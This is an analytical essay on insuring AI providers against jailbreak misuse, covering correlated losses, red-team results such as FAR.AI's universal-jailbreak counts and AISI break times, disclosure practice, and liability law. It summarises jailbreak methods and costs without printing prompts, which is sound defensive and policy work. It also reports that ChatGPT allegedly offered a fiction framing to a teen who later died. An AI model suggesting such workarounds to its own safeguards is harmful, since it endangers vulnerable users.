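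Trends in losses do not settle the question either. The median annual loss from a cybersecurity breach rose from $190,000 to nearly $3 million over 15 years, while cyber insurance was spreading quickly. But attackers also became more capable, and losses might have risen even faster without insurance. Comparing insured companies with uninsured ones does not easily solve this problem, because cautious companies may be more likely to buy insurance.

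Researchers have dealt with that problem better in car insurance. Some US drivers let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. A study that Trout cites found that these volunteers were already safer drivers, and that they became 30 percent safer under monitoring. Few cyber insurers can watch a customer that closely. Pain and Romanosky report that policyholders often neglect the prevention services that come with their policies, sometimes because they fear that what the insurer learns will affect their future premiums.

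Insurers could be strict after the ransomware losses because cover was scarce, and a company that refused to install multi-factor login might not find another insurer. But Trout reports that premiums and losses have since returned to pre-pandemic levels, and he thinks insurers may work less hard at preventing losses when they are competing for customers. They might still require multi-factor login in such a market, because the requirement adds only one line to a form. Checking that every account uses it costs much more and attracts no customers, so insurers would probably drop the checks first.

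Some evidence suggests that insurers' requirement for multi-factor login never reached every company. The Identity Theft Resource Center counted six breaches in 2024 that each affected at least 100 million victims. Pain and Romanosky note that multi-factor login could have prevented four of them. Some of the companies may not have had cyber insurance, so the breaches are stronger evidence of poor security than of insurers' failure to improve it.

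Insurance may have made ransomware more profitable. *The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) argues that when insurers pay ransoms, hackers use the money to finance more frequent and more sophisticated attacks, which increase the demand for insurance. The argument is about incentives, and the paper does not estimate how many extra attacks result. Trout cites anecdotal evidence that bans on ransom insurance may have reduced kidnapping.

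A provider's liability policy doesn't reward attackers in this way, but a criminal who uses a jailbreak to write ransomware collects the ransom from a hospital, whose cyber insurer may pay it. Ransom cover could therefore encourage people to look for jailbreaks even if no provider were insured.

### What Trout thinks insurers can correct

Trout accepts that regulation by insurance can fail, and tries to work out when it succeeds. An insurer can improve on a company's own safety decisions only if something has distorted those decisions. He lists several such distortions and thinks most affect AI providers.

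| Distortion | Why a provider takes too little care | What an insurer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Limited assets | A company cannot lose more than it owns | Charge in advance for losses the company could never pay |
| Research that others can copy | One provider pays for safety research and its competitors benefit too | Fund research that reduces claims from all its customers |
| The race for market share | Other investments may win customers faster than safety does | Set a minimum standard, since the insurer doesn't care which customer wins |
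| Overconfidence | Founders of young companies tend to neglect rare disasters | Assess those disasters carefully, as its own regulators require |
| Short careers | Managers may leave before a rare disaster happens | Turn the distant risk into a premium due this year |

The distortions matter most for rare, very large harms to strangers, such as those from a shared exploit, and less when a product hurts the company's own customers, who can stop buying it. Trout finds some support for this in research on pollution insurance. Cover for small, frequent pollution helped a little at best and sometimes made matters worse, whereas cover for disasters such as oil spills seems to have reduced harm.

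He considers limited assets a minor problem at the largest providers. Alphabet and Microsoft could survive a $20 billion judgment, which he thinks is about the most that any company can insure. A smaller provider might not, and an insurer would have more influence over it.

Trout's main example of success is nuclear power, where American Nuclear Insurers adjusts each plant's premium according to a rating from its engineers' inspections. Most cyber insurers gave up on such individual pricing, but American Nuclear Insurers has managed it for a technology with very few accidents. However, it has a monopoly on legally required cover, so no competitor can win its customers by inspecting less. Reactors also change far more slowly than AI models.

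Trout's cyber example is weaker. In 2017, the year of the worldwide NotPetya and WannaCry attacks, cyber insurers' claims came to only 32.4 percent of their premiums, less than in earlier years. Trout concludes that insurers had priced in major attacks. However, cyber insurers did well partly because most of the insured losses from NotPetya fell on other kinds of policy. He attributes the heavy cyber losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, but the pandemic cannot explain the surge in ransomware claims that, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, began in 2019.

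Even if Trout is right about the cyber insurance industry's profits, that doesn't refute the sceptics, because an insurer can profit overall while charging careful and careless customers the same. Trout acknowledges that these profits are little evidence that insurers price individual policies accurately. Only individual pricing could reward a provider for better safeguards.

He also replies that an insurer that can't tell how much a precaution should lower the premium can still refuse to cover businesses that don't take it, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor login. He adds that a crude premium that rises with the size of a business at least discourages reckless expansion. If competition leads providers to release models too quickly and too widely, a charge on growth could reduce harm even if it did nothing to improve the safeguards.

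That second reply is less persuasive for jailbreaks. If a premium based on revenue leads one provider to serve fewer customers, an attacker can still open the one account they need, with a competitor if necessary. The premium might reduce ordinary accidents roughly in line with use, but misuse by determined criminals could stay much the same.

### Applying the conditions to jailbreaks

Jailbreak misuse is criminal and changes quickly, which Trout says makes an insurer's work harder, but it also involves a few large providers, which Trout says makes that work easier.

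He expects insurers to struggle with deliberate misuse, and writes that they "will never replace the police". An insurer can influence the provider that failed to stop an attack, but not the attacker, who is not its customer. If that provider blocks a jailbreak, the attacker may try the same request on another company's model. The first provider's insurer would then record fewer claims although the total harm had hardly changed. An insurer that covered every provider would see the claims move from one to another and have a reason to help all of them fix the weakness.

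Rapid change makes it hard to know which precautions will keep working. Trout points out that insurers can't start small and wait for claims data when the risk is a catastrophe, so they tend to leave the market. CSIS says this is happening with AI and describes insurers as "regulating by withdrawal". It cites an April 2026 report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages. An insurer that excludes jailbreaks sets no standard for safeguards, although the provider then has a reason to be careful because it must bear its own losses.

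An insurer that stayed could ask for precautions that don't depend on the latest attack. It might require a provider to keep good logs and answer any warning about a jailbreak within two days. Moonshot's six weeks of silence would have broken the two-day rule whatever the jailbreak was.

Vulnerability to jailbreaks may also be easier to assess than ordinary cybersecurity. Inspecting a company's network requires access to many kinds of hardware and software, whereas a tester can attack a chatbot through the same interface that criminals use. An insurer would learn much more from tests like those of Timm and colleagues, which revealed large differences between leading models, than from a questionnaire asking whether the provider had a content filter. A provider could truthfully answer yes and still be vulnerable to a universal jailbreak.

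The small number of providers should help too, because insurers work harder on a few large policies than on many small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention, but the largest standalone AI policies in 2026 offered about half that. Providers are also unusually powerful customers, because they know far more about their models than insurers do and the richest could insure themselves if an insurer asked for too much. Trout's proposed mandate tries to prevent this by barring pure captives and encouraging a single specialised insurer. He notes that even Abraham and Schwarcz agree that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses.

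A single insurer could create a new problem, however, if providers are liable only for negligence. Courts in practice judge negligence by comparing a company's conduct with the rest of its industry. If one of ten providers develops a much better filter and puts it into use, victims can argue that the other nine were negligent not to have it. An insurer that covers all ten might therefore prefer that nobody develop the filter. Trout recognises this danger and thinks regulation by insurance works better with strict liability. A provider would then pay however good its safeguards were, so its insurer would gain little from keeping the industry's standards low, and lawyers would have less reason to hide evidence of carelessness.

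### Reporting and testing instead

Schwarcz and Wolff would rely on rules that apply before anyone is hurt, with regulators requiring companies to report harms from AI and carry out audits and tests. They admit that regulators would have many of the same difficulties as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require. But unlike an insurer, a regulator can compel every company to report an incident.

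Schwarcz and Wolff approve of California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and their safeguards against them. They contrast it with the slow progress on cybersecurity. California passed the first US law on data breach notification in 2002, but Congress did not pass a broader reporting law for cyber incidents at critical infrastructure until 2022. They blame much of the delay on regulators' belief that insurers would collect the data.

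Mandatory reporting is compatible with insurance and would probably improve it. Schwarcz and Wolff think earlier reporting would have led to "a stronger cyber insurance industry". But lawmakers may lose another decade if they wait to see what insurers achieve before requiring reporting.

Trout shares the worry that private regulation could crowd out public regulation, but also gives examples of the two working together. US car insurers funded research into safer vehicles and then lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory. An AI insurer could likewise learn which safeguards stop the most jailbreaks and lobby for a law that requires providers to use them, including providers it doesn't insure.

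The sceptics' preference for reporting over liability is harder to reconcile with insurance. SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A large provider does not need to insure against a fine of that size, but it would want cover against victims' lawsuits. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group on AI policy that insurance probably won't work without liability, because companies would not otherwise bear the cost of the harm they cause. A law that replaced liability with reporting would therefore improve insurers' data but reduce demand for their cover.

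If lawmakers kept both liability insurance and mandatory incident reporting, the reporting could counter one bad habit that insurance encourages, which is not recording how a jailbreak got past a provider's safeguards. A lawyer may persuade a provider not to write this down, but cannot properly advise it to ignore a legal duty to report the incident.

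## Does one jailbreak reach every provider?

In the example of ten providers, a small change in the chance of a shared exploit raised the insurer's 1-in-200-year loss from $1 billion to $5 billion. The overlap between the providers' weaknesses determines which figure is more accurate.

Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. In April 2025 the security firm HiddenLayer reported that a single prompt got past the safeguards of all the main vendors. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *From safety research prompt to cross-model universal*, describes a prompt that worked on several companies' models, but very unevenly. When neither model used extended reasoning, it succeeded 99.4 percent of the time on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 20 percent of the time on the later Kimi K3.

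Such reports prove that one jailbreak can work on several providers' models, but they come from people who had already found a prompt that does. An insurer also needs to know how many jailbreaks fail to work across providers. This requires running the same attacks on every model and counting the failures.

### Four models and 1,500 attacks

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, published such a test in July 2026 as its AI Security Leaderboard. Timm and colleagues tested the flagship models of four providers: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A computer assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

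The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they first tried each attack on eight requests per field. If it succeeded on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 more. The attacks that remained had to succeed on three-quarters of all 72 to count as universal.

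| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs for Grok and Gemini are the team's spending on each model divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, so they apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who wants one jailbreak and pays to confirm that it is reliable. That attacker would spend $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the field. These ranges exclude biology, because the random attacks produced no universal jailbreak there on any of the four models.

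The average cost of a jailbreak is more than a hundred times as high on the two strongest models as on the weakest. For an attacker who wants one confirmed jailbreak, the gap is at least roughly 70-fold for cyberattacks and 140-fold for chemical weapons. Gaps this wide are good evidence against the idea that any jailbreak affects every provider. Of the 448 attacks the team found to be universal on Grok, none was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack can't work on all four models more often than it works on the most resistant one, so the cheap jailbreaks that amateurs are most likely to find are also the most likely to work only on the weaker providers' models.

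The differences between providers also seem to persist from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had no universal jailbreaks in the same test either, whereas Grok 4.3 had many. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defences, in which separate systems screen what users ask, how the model reasons and what it answers. Using other data, AISI found almost no relation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, and similarly concluded that the developer's effort matters most.

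The two weaker models, Grok and Gemini, do share weaknesses, though. Of the 500 expert-chosen attacks, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 were universal on Gemini. Those add up to 616, so at least 116 attacks must have been universal on both, though perhaps in different fields. An insurer that covered Google and SpaceXAI would therefore have had an accumulation problem in July 2026. A shared exploit that hit only five of the ten providers in the earlier example would still cost $2.5 billion, more than twice the 1-in-200-year loss for independent risks.

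### What the test left out

The zeros for the strongest models depend on how thoroughly FAR.AI searched. When 1,000 random attempts all fail, a standard rule of thumb gives 95 percent confidence only that the true success rate is below about 3 in 1,000. The 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so a rate just under that limit would leave some 300,000 working jailbreaks. The same calculation gives the $14,000 figure, which is the least an attacker should expect to spend on this kind of random search if a working jailbreak exists. A ransomware gang could easily afford that minimum, but the calculation doesn't put an upper limit on the cost.

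Timm and colleagues also used only static attacks, which don't adapt to the model's replies. Adaptive attacks cost more to run but can break models that withstand static ones. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has said explicitly that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. The automated graders were also strict, and people who checked a sample of responses found that the graders had missed about 24 percent of the successful jailbreaks.

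In an adaptive attack, the attacker tunes a prompt against one provider's defences. The resulting prompt may fail against other providers, but the same tuning method may work against all of them. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If criminals had a tool like that, they could make a separate jailbreak for each provider in the same week, and the insurer's losses would arrive together even though the providers had no jailbreak in common.

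Timm and colleagues adapted most of the public prompts they collected because they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known attacks. They think the underlying mechanism transfers between models, rather than the wording. A test that counted only identical prompts working on several models would therefore understate the risk.

### How long expert testers need

AISI's specialists spend hours on a single system, so their results fill part of the gap. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two leading models released six months apart. Testers took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model, using a publicly known weakness. On the later model, they took more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, has estimated that finding a jailbreak takes about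 five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*).

The pattern has continued with newer models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

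Before it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours, according to the security firm Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety documentation. OpenAI blocked the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The same model family had no universal jailbreaks on FAR.AI's leaderboard. A "strong" rating there therefore means that finding a universal jailbreak is impractical for someone recombining public techniques, but a skilled team may still find one in a day.

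Claude Fable 5 had the better record that summer. Anthropic said that its own staff and outside testers, including AISI, had attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before release without finding a universal jailbreak. By 30 June the company still knew of none.

Providers have released new models since then. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). Those figures seem to measure only the model's own refusals, not the separate filters around it, which would explain how GPT-5.6 Sol could score 59 percent and still withstand FAR.AI's attacks. The order of the providers may also be changing. Grok 4.7 came third in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, an undated ranking with a different design, so an insurer should not treat SpaceXAI's result from July as permanent.

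Each of these times and scores describes one provider. If AISI needs six hours to break one model and seven to break another, an attacker with similar skills needs 13 hours for both, unless the first jailbreak also works on the second model. AISI's published times don't show how often that happens.

### Three things that must coincide

A weakness shared by two providers causes correlated losses only if attackers learn of it at both providers at about the same time and do serious harm before the providers block it.

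Companies that build their defences in similar ways are likely to share weaknesses. FAR.AI wants every provider to adopt the methods that the strongest ones already use. That would stop most of the jailbreaks in its test and would surely reduce total harm, but like any common standard, it would also give providers more weaknesses in common. An insurer would probably still benefit, although its expected claims would fall faster than its claims in the worst year.

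Attackers of every provider can most easily learn of a jailbreak at the same time when someone publishes it, for example on social media. A criminal who finds one privately has a reason to keep it secret, because wide use would lead providers to fix it.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that the weakest models largely determine how secure everyone is, because attackers can move on when one model refuses. Uneven safeguards therefore concentrate misuse on a few providers. The provider with the $58 jailbreak could face many claims from a technique that would also have worked, with more effort, on a competitor's model. That provider's insurer would then have large losses, while the other providers' insurers might see no extra claims.

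### The number an insurer needs

The most useful single measure would be the chance that a jailbreak found on one provider's model also works on another's before either provider has fixed it. Call this chance t, for transfer. Let m be the chance that, if a jailbreak transfers, someone misuses it on the second model in time and causes a large claim there.

Suppose each provider has an annual chance p of a large claim, and provider A has just had one. Provider B will have a claim from the same jailbreak with probability t × m. If it doesn't, it still faces its usual risk p. The chance of a claim at B, given one at A, is therefore:

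c = tm + (1 − tm)p

For two yes-or-no events with the same probability p, the covariance is pc − p² and each variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the first by the second gives the correlation r = (c − p)/(1 − p). Putting in the formula for c leaves a simple result:

r = t × m

As an invented example, if half of all jailbreaks transfer, and a quarter of those lead to a large claim at the second provider in time, the correlation is 0.125. By the earlier pooling formula, a pool of unlimited such policies would be no steadier than a pool of eight independent ones. If providers fixed jailbreaks fast enough to halve m, from a quarter to an eighth, the pool would be equivalent to 16 independent policies.

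Nobody appears to publish t. Timm and colleagues come closest, with a chart of six techniques on the two weaker models. Three of the techniques raised the success rate fairly consistently across both models and all the fields, and the other three helped in some cases but not others. That is useful to engineers but doesn't say how often a complete jailbreak transfers. The published totals for the 500 expert-chosen attacks do set some limits:

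| Jailbreak universal on | Also universal on | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 | at least 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% to 60% |
| Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol | any of the others | unknown, since the test found none |

The lower limits assume the minimum overlap of 116 attacks, and the upper limit of 60 percent assumes that all 231 of Gemini's jailbreaks also worked on Grok. The shares don't account for the possibility that a jailbreak worked in different fields on the two models. The attacks also resemble each other, so the shares are a rough guide at best.

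Transfer depends on direction. Jailbreaks from weak models did not work on strong ones. The last row, transfer from strong models to weak ones, is unknown, and it matters most for insuring against a jailbreak that hits every provider, because such a jailbreak has to defeat the strongest safeguards. A jailbreak that does so might work easily on weaker models, since it has already beaten better defences, or it might exploit a quirk of one company's filters and fail everywhere else. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 could help to settle this if testers ran them on other providers' models.

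FAR.AI could publish much of the table with exact figures, because it already ran every attack on all four models. Measuring how long each jailbreak keeps working would take more work, because a tester would have to run each new one on every provider's model the day it was discovered, and again every few days until it stopped working. An insurer could use such results to avoid covering two providers that fail together, even before anyone tries to set premiums from test scores.

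### How fast a fix arrives: the Fable 5 suspension

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the best-documented case of a provider fixing a reported jailbreak. Anthropic received the government's order on the evening of 12 June and cut off all users because it could not reliably check their nationality in real time. *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026) reported the suspension within hours. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

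The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards before the model returned.

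The fix took at most 18 days. It may have been ready sooner, since the 18 days include the government's review. But Anthropic had unusually strong reasons to hurry, because its newest product was off the market. With the fix in place, the classifier also wrongly flags harmless coding requests more often. A provider with no government order to satisfy, and with customers who complain about refusals, might choose a narrower or slower fix.

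The case doesn't show whether one jailbreak can work on several providers' models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and its own older Claude Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. They did so without a jailbreak because their safeguards didn't block such requests. An investigator who found the same exploit code coming from five companies' models might conclude that one jailbreak had worked on all five, when only one of them had a safeguard that blocked the request.

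### Who warns the other providers

A jailbreak that one provider has fixed can still work on the others, so m depends heavily on whether the first provider's knowledge reaches them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how poorly this knowledge spreads. Gleave's organisation tests models for several providers and would presumably gain from more openness, but much of the account consists of programme rules that anyone can read.

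OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders who report jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction, but only if they sign a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether someone who has signed one may tell a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. The rules are therefore least helpful for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, which insurers fear most. One provider could fix such a jailbreak while the researcher who reported it remained unsure whether they could legally warn the other four.

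Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The two researchers suspect that some of this silence comes from fear of lawsuits, because an acknowledged warning could help prove negligence.

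Some channels exist for sharing information about jailbreaks across companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but outsiders can't tell how much they use it. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks that requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other companies. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated fixes for software vulnerabilities across companies since 1988.

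Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and create a clearing house that warns every affected provider at once, gives them a limited time to fix the problem, and publishes how long each one took. An insurer would need those repair times to estimate m.

Providers have also started to agree on how to rate a jailbreak's severity. The framework that Anthropic proposed in June, and was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scores four things: how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. None of them measures whether the jailbreak works on another provider's model. A fifth score for this would take little work to add, since the companies drafting the framework could test each other's jailbreaks on their own models.

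### Models that nobody can recall

A provider can fix a jailbreak quickly only if it runs the model itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers, cheaply strip out the training that makes it refuse, and switch off any additional filters. Davies has estimated that such models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write many of the harmful requests for their test.

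*Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's separate study of that model, found that people could reuse one fixed attack across many requests. The developer can't patch downloaded copies, so a jailbreak posted online keeps working on them indefinitely. If a shared exploit also worked on a model like this, the misuse would not stop after a week, and the claims could fall in several policy years.

Open-weight models also limit how much extra harm a shared exploit of closed models can do. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A criminal who needs only the abilities closed models had about half a year ago can download an open-weight model instead of jailbreaking Claude or GPT. A shared exploit therefore adds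 danger mainly by giving access to abilities that only the newest closed models have.

If five hundred software firms build products on copies of the same open-weight model, one jailbreak may work on all five hundred products, and no provider can block it for them. Each firm has to add its own filter or switch to another model, and an insurer that covers them all remains exposed until the last firm has done so.

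## Would misuse produce valid claims, and would they count as one event?

A shared exploit could do enormous harm and still cost liability insurers little. Apart from legal costs, insurers pay only if victims can show that a provider or deployer, and not just the criminal, owes them money. No US court appears to have decided whether a provider or deployer is liable for harm caused through a jailbreak.

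Two possible claimants are the family of the patient who died after ransomware from a jailbroken chatbot shut down a hospital, and a retired teacher who sent $200,000 to a fraudster whose messages a jailbroken chatbot had written. Both examples assume that no AI exclusion applies. To win a negligence claim, each claimant must show that the provider owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

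### Duty and the attacker's crime

People in the US generally have no duty to protect strangers from other people's crimes. But they must take reasonable care when their own conduct creates a risk of physical harm, according to the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law cited in *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026). A provider would say that the criminal created the risk, and the family would answer that the provider's own model wrote the ransomware.

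Two lawsuits against manufacturers over terrorist attacks had different outcomes. In 1999 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against companies whose fertiliser had gone into the 1993 World Trade Center bomb. It held that the makers had no duty to prevent bombing because it was so foreign to the purpose of fertiliser. In 2003 a federal judge let victims of the September 11 attacks sue Boeing over cockpit doors that had failed to keep the hijackers out, reasoning that Boeing should have foreseen this danger.

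A chatbot's safeguards are more like the cockpit door in the Boeing case, since providers build them to stop criminals. But the Boeing ruling only allowed the case to continue, and New York's highest court had decided in 2001 that gun makers, in marketing their guns, owed no duty of care to people shot with illegally obtained handguns.

A provider would also argue that the attack was an intervening crime that broke the chain of causation. Courts accept this argument when nobody could have foreseen the crime, but usually reject it when the defendant should have guarded against that crime. OpenAI gave AISI a set of malicious cyber requests to test GPT-5.5 with, so it would struggle to argue that such requests were unforeseeable.

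The teacher's claim faces a different obstacle, because US negligence law usually doesn't compensate a stranger for a purely financial loss, and the fraud injured nobody and damaged no property. Many businesses that lose only income to malware would face the same obstacle. Fraud may be the most common result of a shared exploit, but it would probably lead to fewer valid claims than a smaller number of physical injuries.

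### When every provider fails the same test

A successful jailbreak doesn't prove that the provider was careless. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and the law requires reasonable care, not perfection. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of how careful its makers were. If the same jailbreak defeated five companies' different safeguards, each company could argue that no reasonable competitor had done better.

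That argument has limits. In a 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried such radios, but the appeals court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A jailbreak that works on every provider could be evidence that the AI industry has been too slow as well. Most of the 67 techniques that FAR.AI combined came from public sources, so a victim could ask why five companies had all failed to test for a method that anyone could read about.

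The answer may change within days.

| When the attack happened | The provider's best argument | The victim's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone had reported the jailbreak | Nobody knew of it, and every competitor was vulnerable too | It was a variation on a published technique |
| After a researcher had warned the provider | A safe fix takes time | The provider knew and left the model running |
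| After a competitor had blocked it | The competitor's model works differently | A fix existed |

The last row creates an odd incentive. US courts generally don't let a victim use a defendant's own later repair to prove negligence, because that would discourage repairs. The rule usually doesn't exclude evidence of someone else's repair, so the first provider to block a shared exploit may supply the best evidence against the other four. A clearing house for jailbreak warnings would also record the hour each provider learned of the exploit.

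Providers hit by the same exploit don't necessarily have the same defence. An insurer covering all five providers might owe nothing for Monday's attacks and a large sum for Friday's.

### Whether the model's help made a difference

California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). A provider would argue that the attacker could have found the same help elsewhere.

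The argument that a jailbreak made no difference is a good one when the help was freely available. In the Fable 5 case, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit code, so a victim of that code would struggle to show that the jailbreak had added anything.

The argument that the attacker could have used another model is weaker when the only alternative was to jailbreak a competitor. If each of five careless providers could avoid liability by arguing that the attacker could have used the other four, the victims would recover nothing, and courts have resisted results like that. In 1948 California's supreme court heard the case of a man who was shot when two hunters both fired carelessly towards him. He couldn't prove whose shot had hit him, so the court made each hunter prove that it wasn't his. A hospital that knows a jailbroken model wrote the malware, but not whose model, might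 try the same approach and sue all five providers, so a single attack could bring claims on five policies.

A provider that bears little of the blame can still owe a lot. In California, each negligent defendant can owe all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only its own share of the damages for pain and grief. Suppose a jury awards the family $6 million for economic losses and $4 million for grief, and assigns the provider 5 percent of the fault. If nobody else can pay, the provider owes $6 million plus 5 percent of $4 million, or $6.2 million.

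### Strict product liability in the US and Europe

Under strict product liability, the family would only have to prove that the provider sold a defective product that caused the death. In the US, the first dispute would be over whether the AI system counts as a product. The Restatement's definition, which Mukherjee and Chang quote, centres on "tangible personal property", and OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court could review the point.

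If a chatbot is a product, a court must then decide whether its design was defective. Many states require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. The victim can point to competitors' safeguards if the jailbreak failed on their models, but if it worked on all of them, the victim needs an expert to describe a safeguard that nobody had yet built. In California, by contrast, once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

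Misuse does not automatically defeat the claim in either kind of state. A manufacturer must allow for misuse it can foresee, and providers foresee jailbreaks, since they pay people to find them.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has also barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law still allows arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so a provider can blame the jailbreaker. Victims cannot sue under SB 53, the state's reporting law, but their lawyers can compare a provider's conduct with the safety plan it published.

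European law gives less weight to the attacker's crime. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. The manufacturer of a defective product is no less liable to the victim when a third party's act also contributed to the harm. The directive's preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. A jailbreak isn't quite the same as such an exploit, but the reasoning fits it well. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

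Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Property and data used purely for business are excluded. The patient's family could sue, but the hospital couldn't recover its lost income and the teacher couldn't recover the $200,000. The hospital and the teacher would have to rely on national rules on fault, because the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

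Manufacturers also have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although countries may exclude this defence. It depends on what anyone could have known, so showing that five providers didn't know about the defect would not be enough. One published paper describing the technique might defeat the defence.

### Circumvention as a defence in court

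*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known case in which a provider has blamed a user for getting around its safeguards. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his family sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. In November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Gizmodo reported that OpenAI also said he had broken its rules, including one against bypassing ChatGPT's safety measures. Futurism quoted the company as attributing any harm to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use".

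The word "unforeseeable" may be the hardest to defend, because a company can't easily call a workaround unforeseeable if its own product suggested it. According to the family's complaint, ChatGPT had offered to discuss the subject if he was asking for a piece of fiction.

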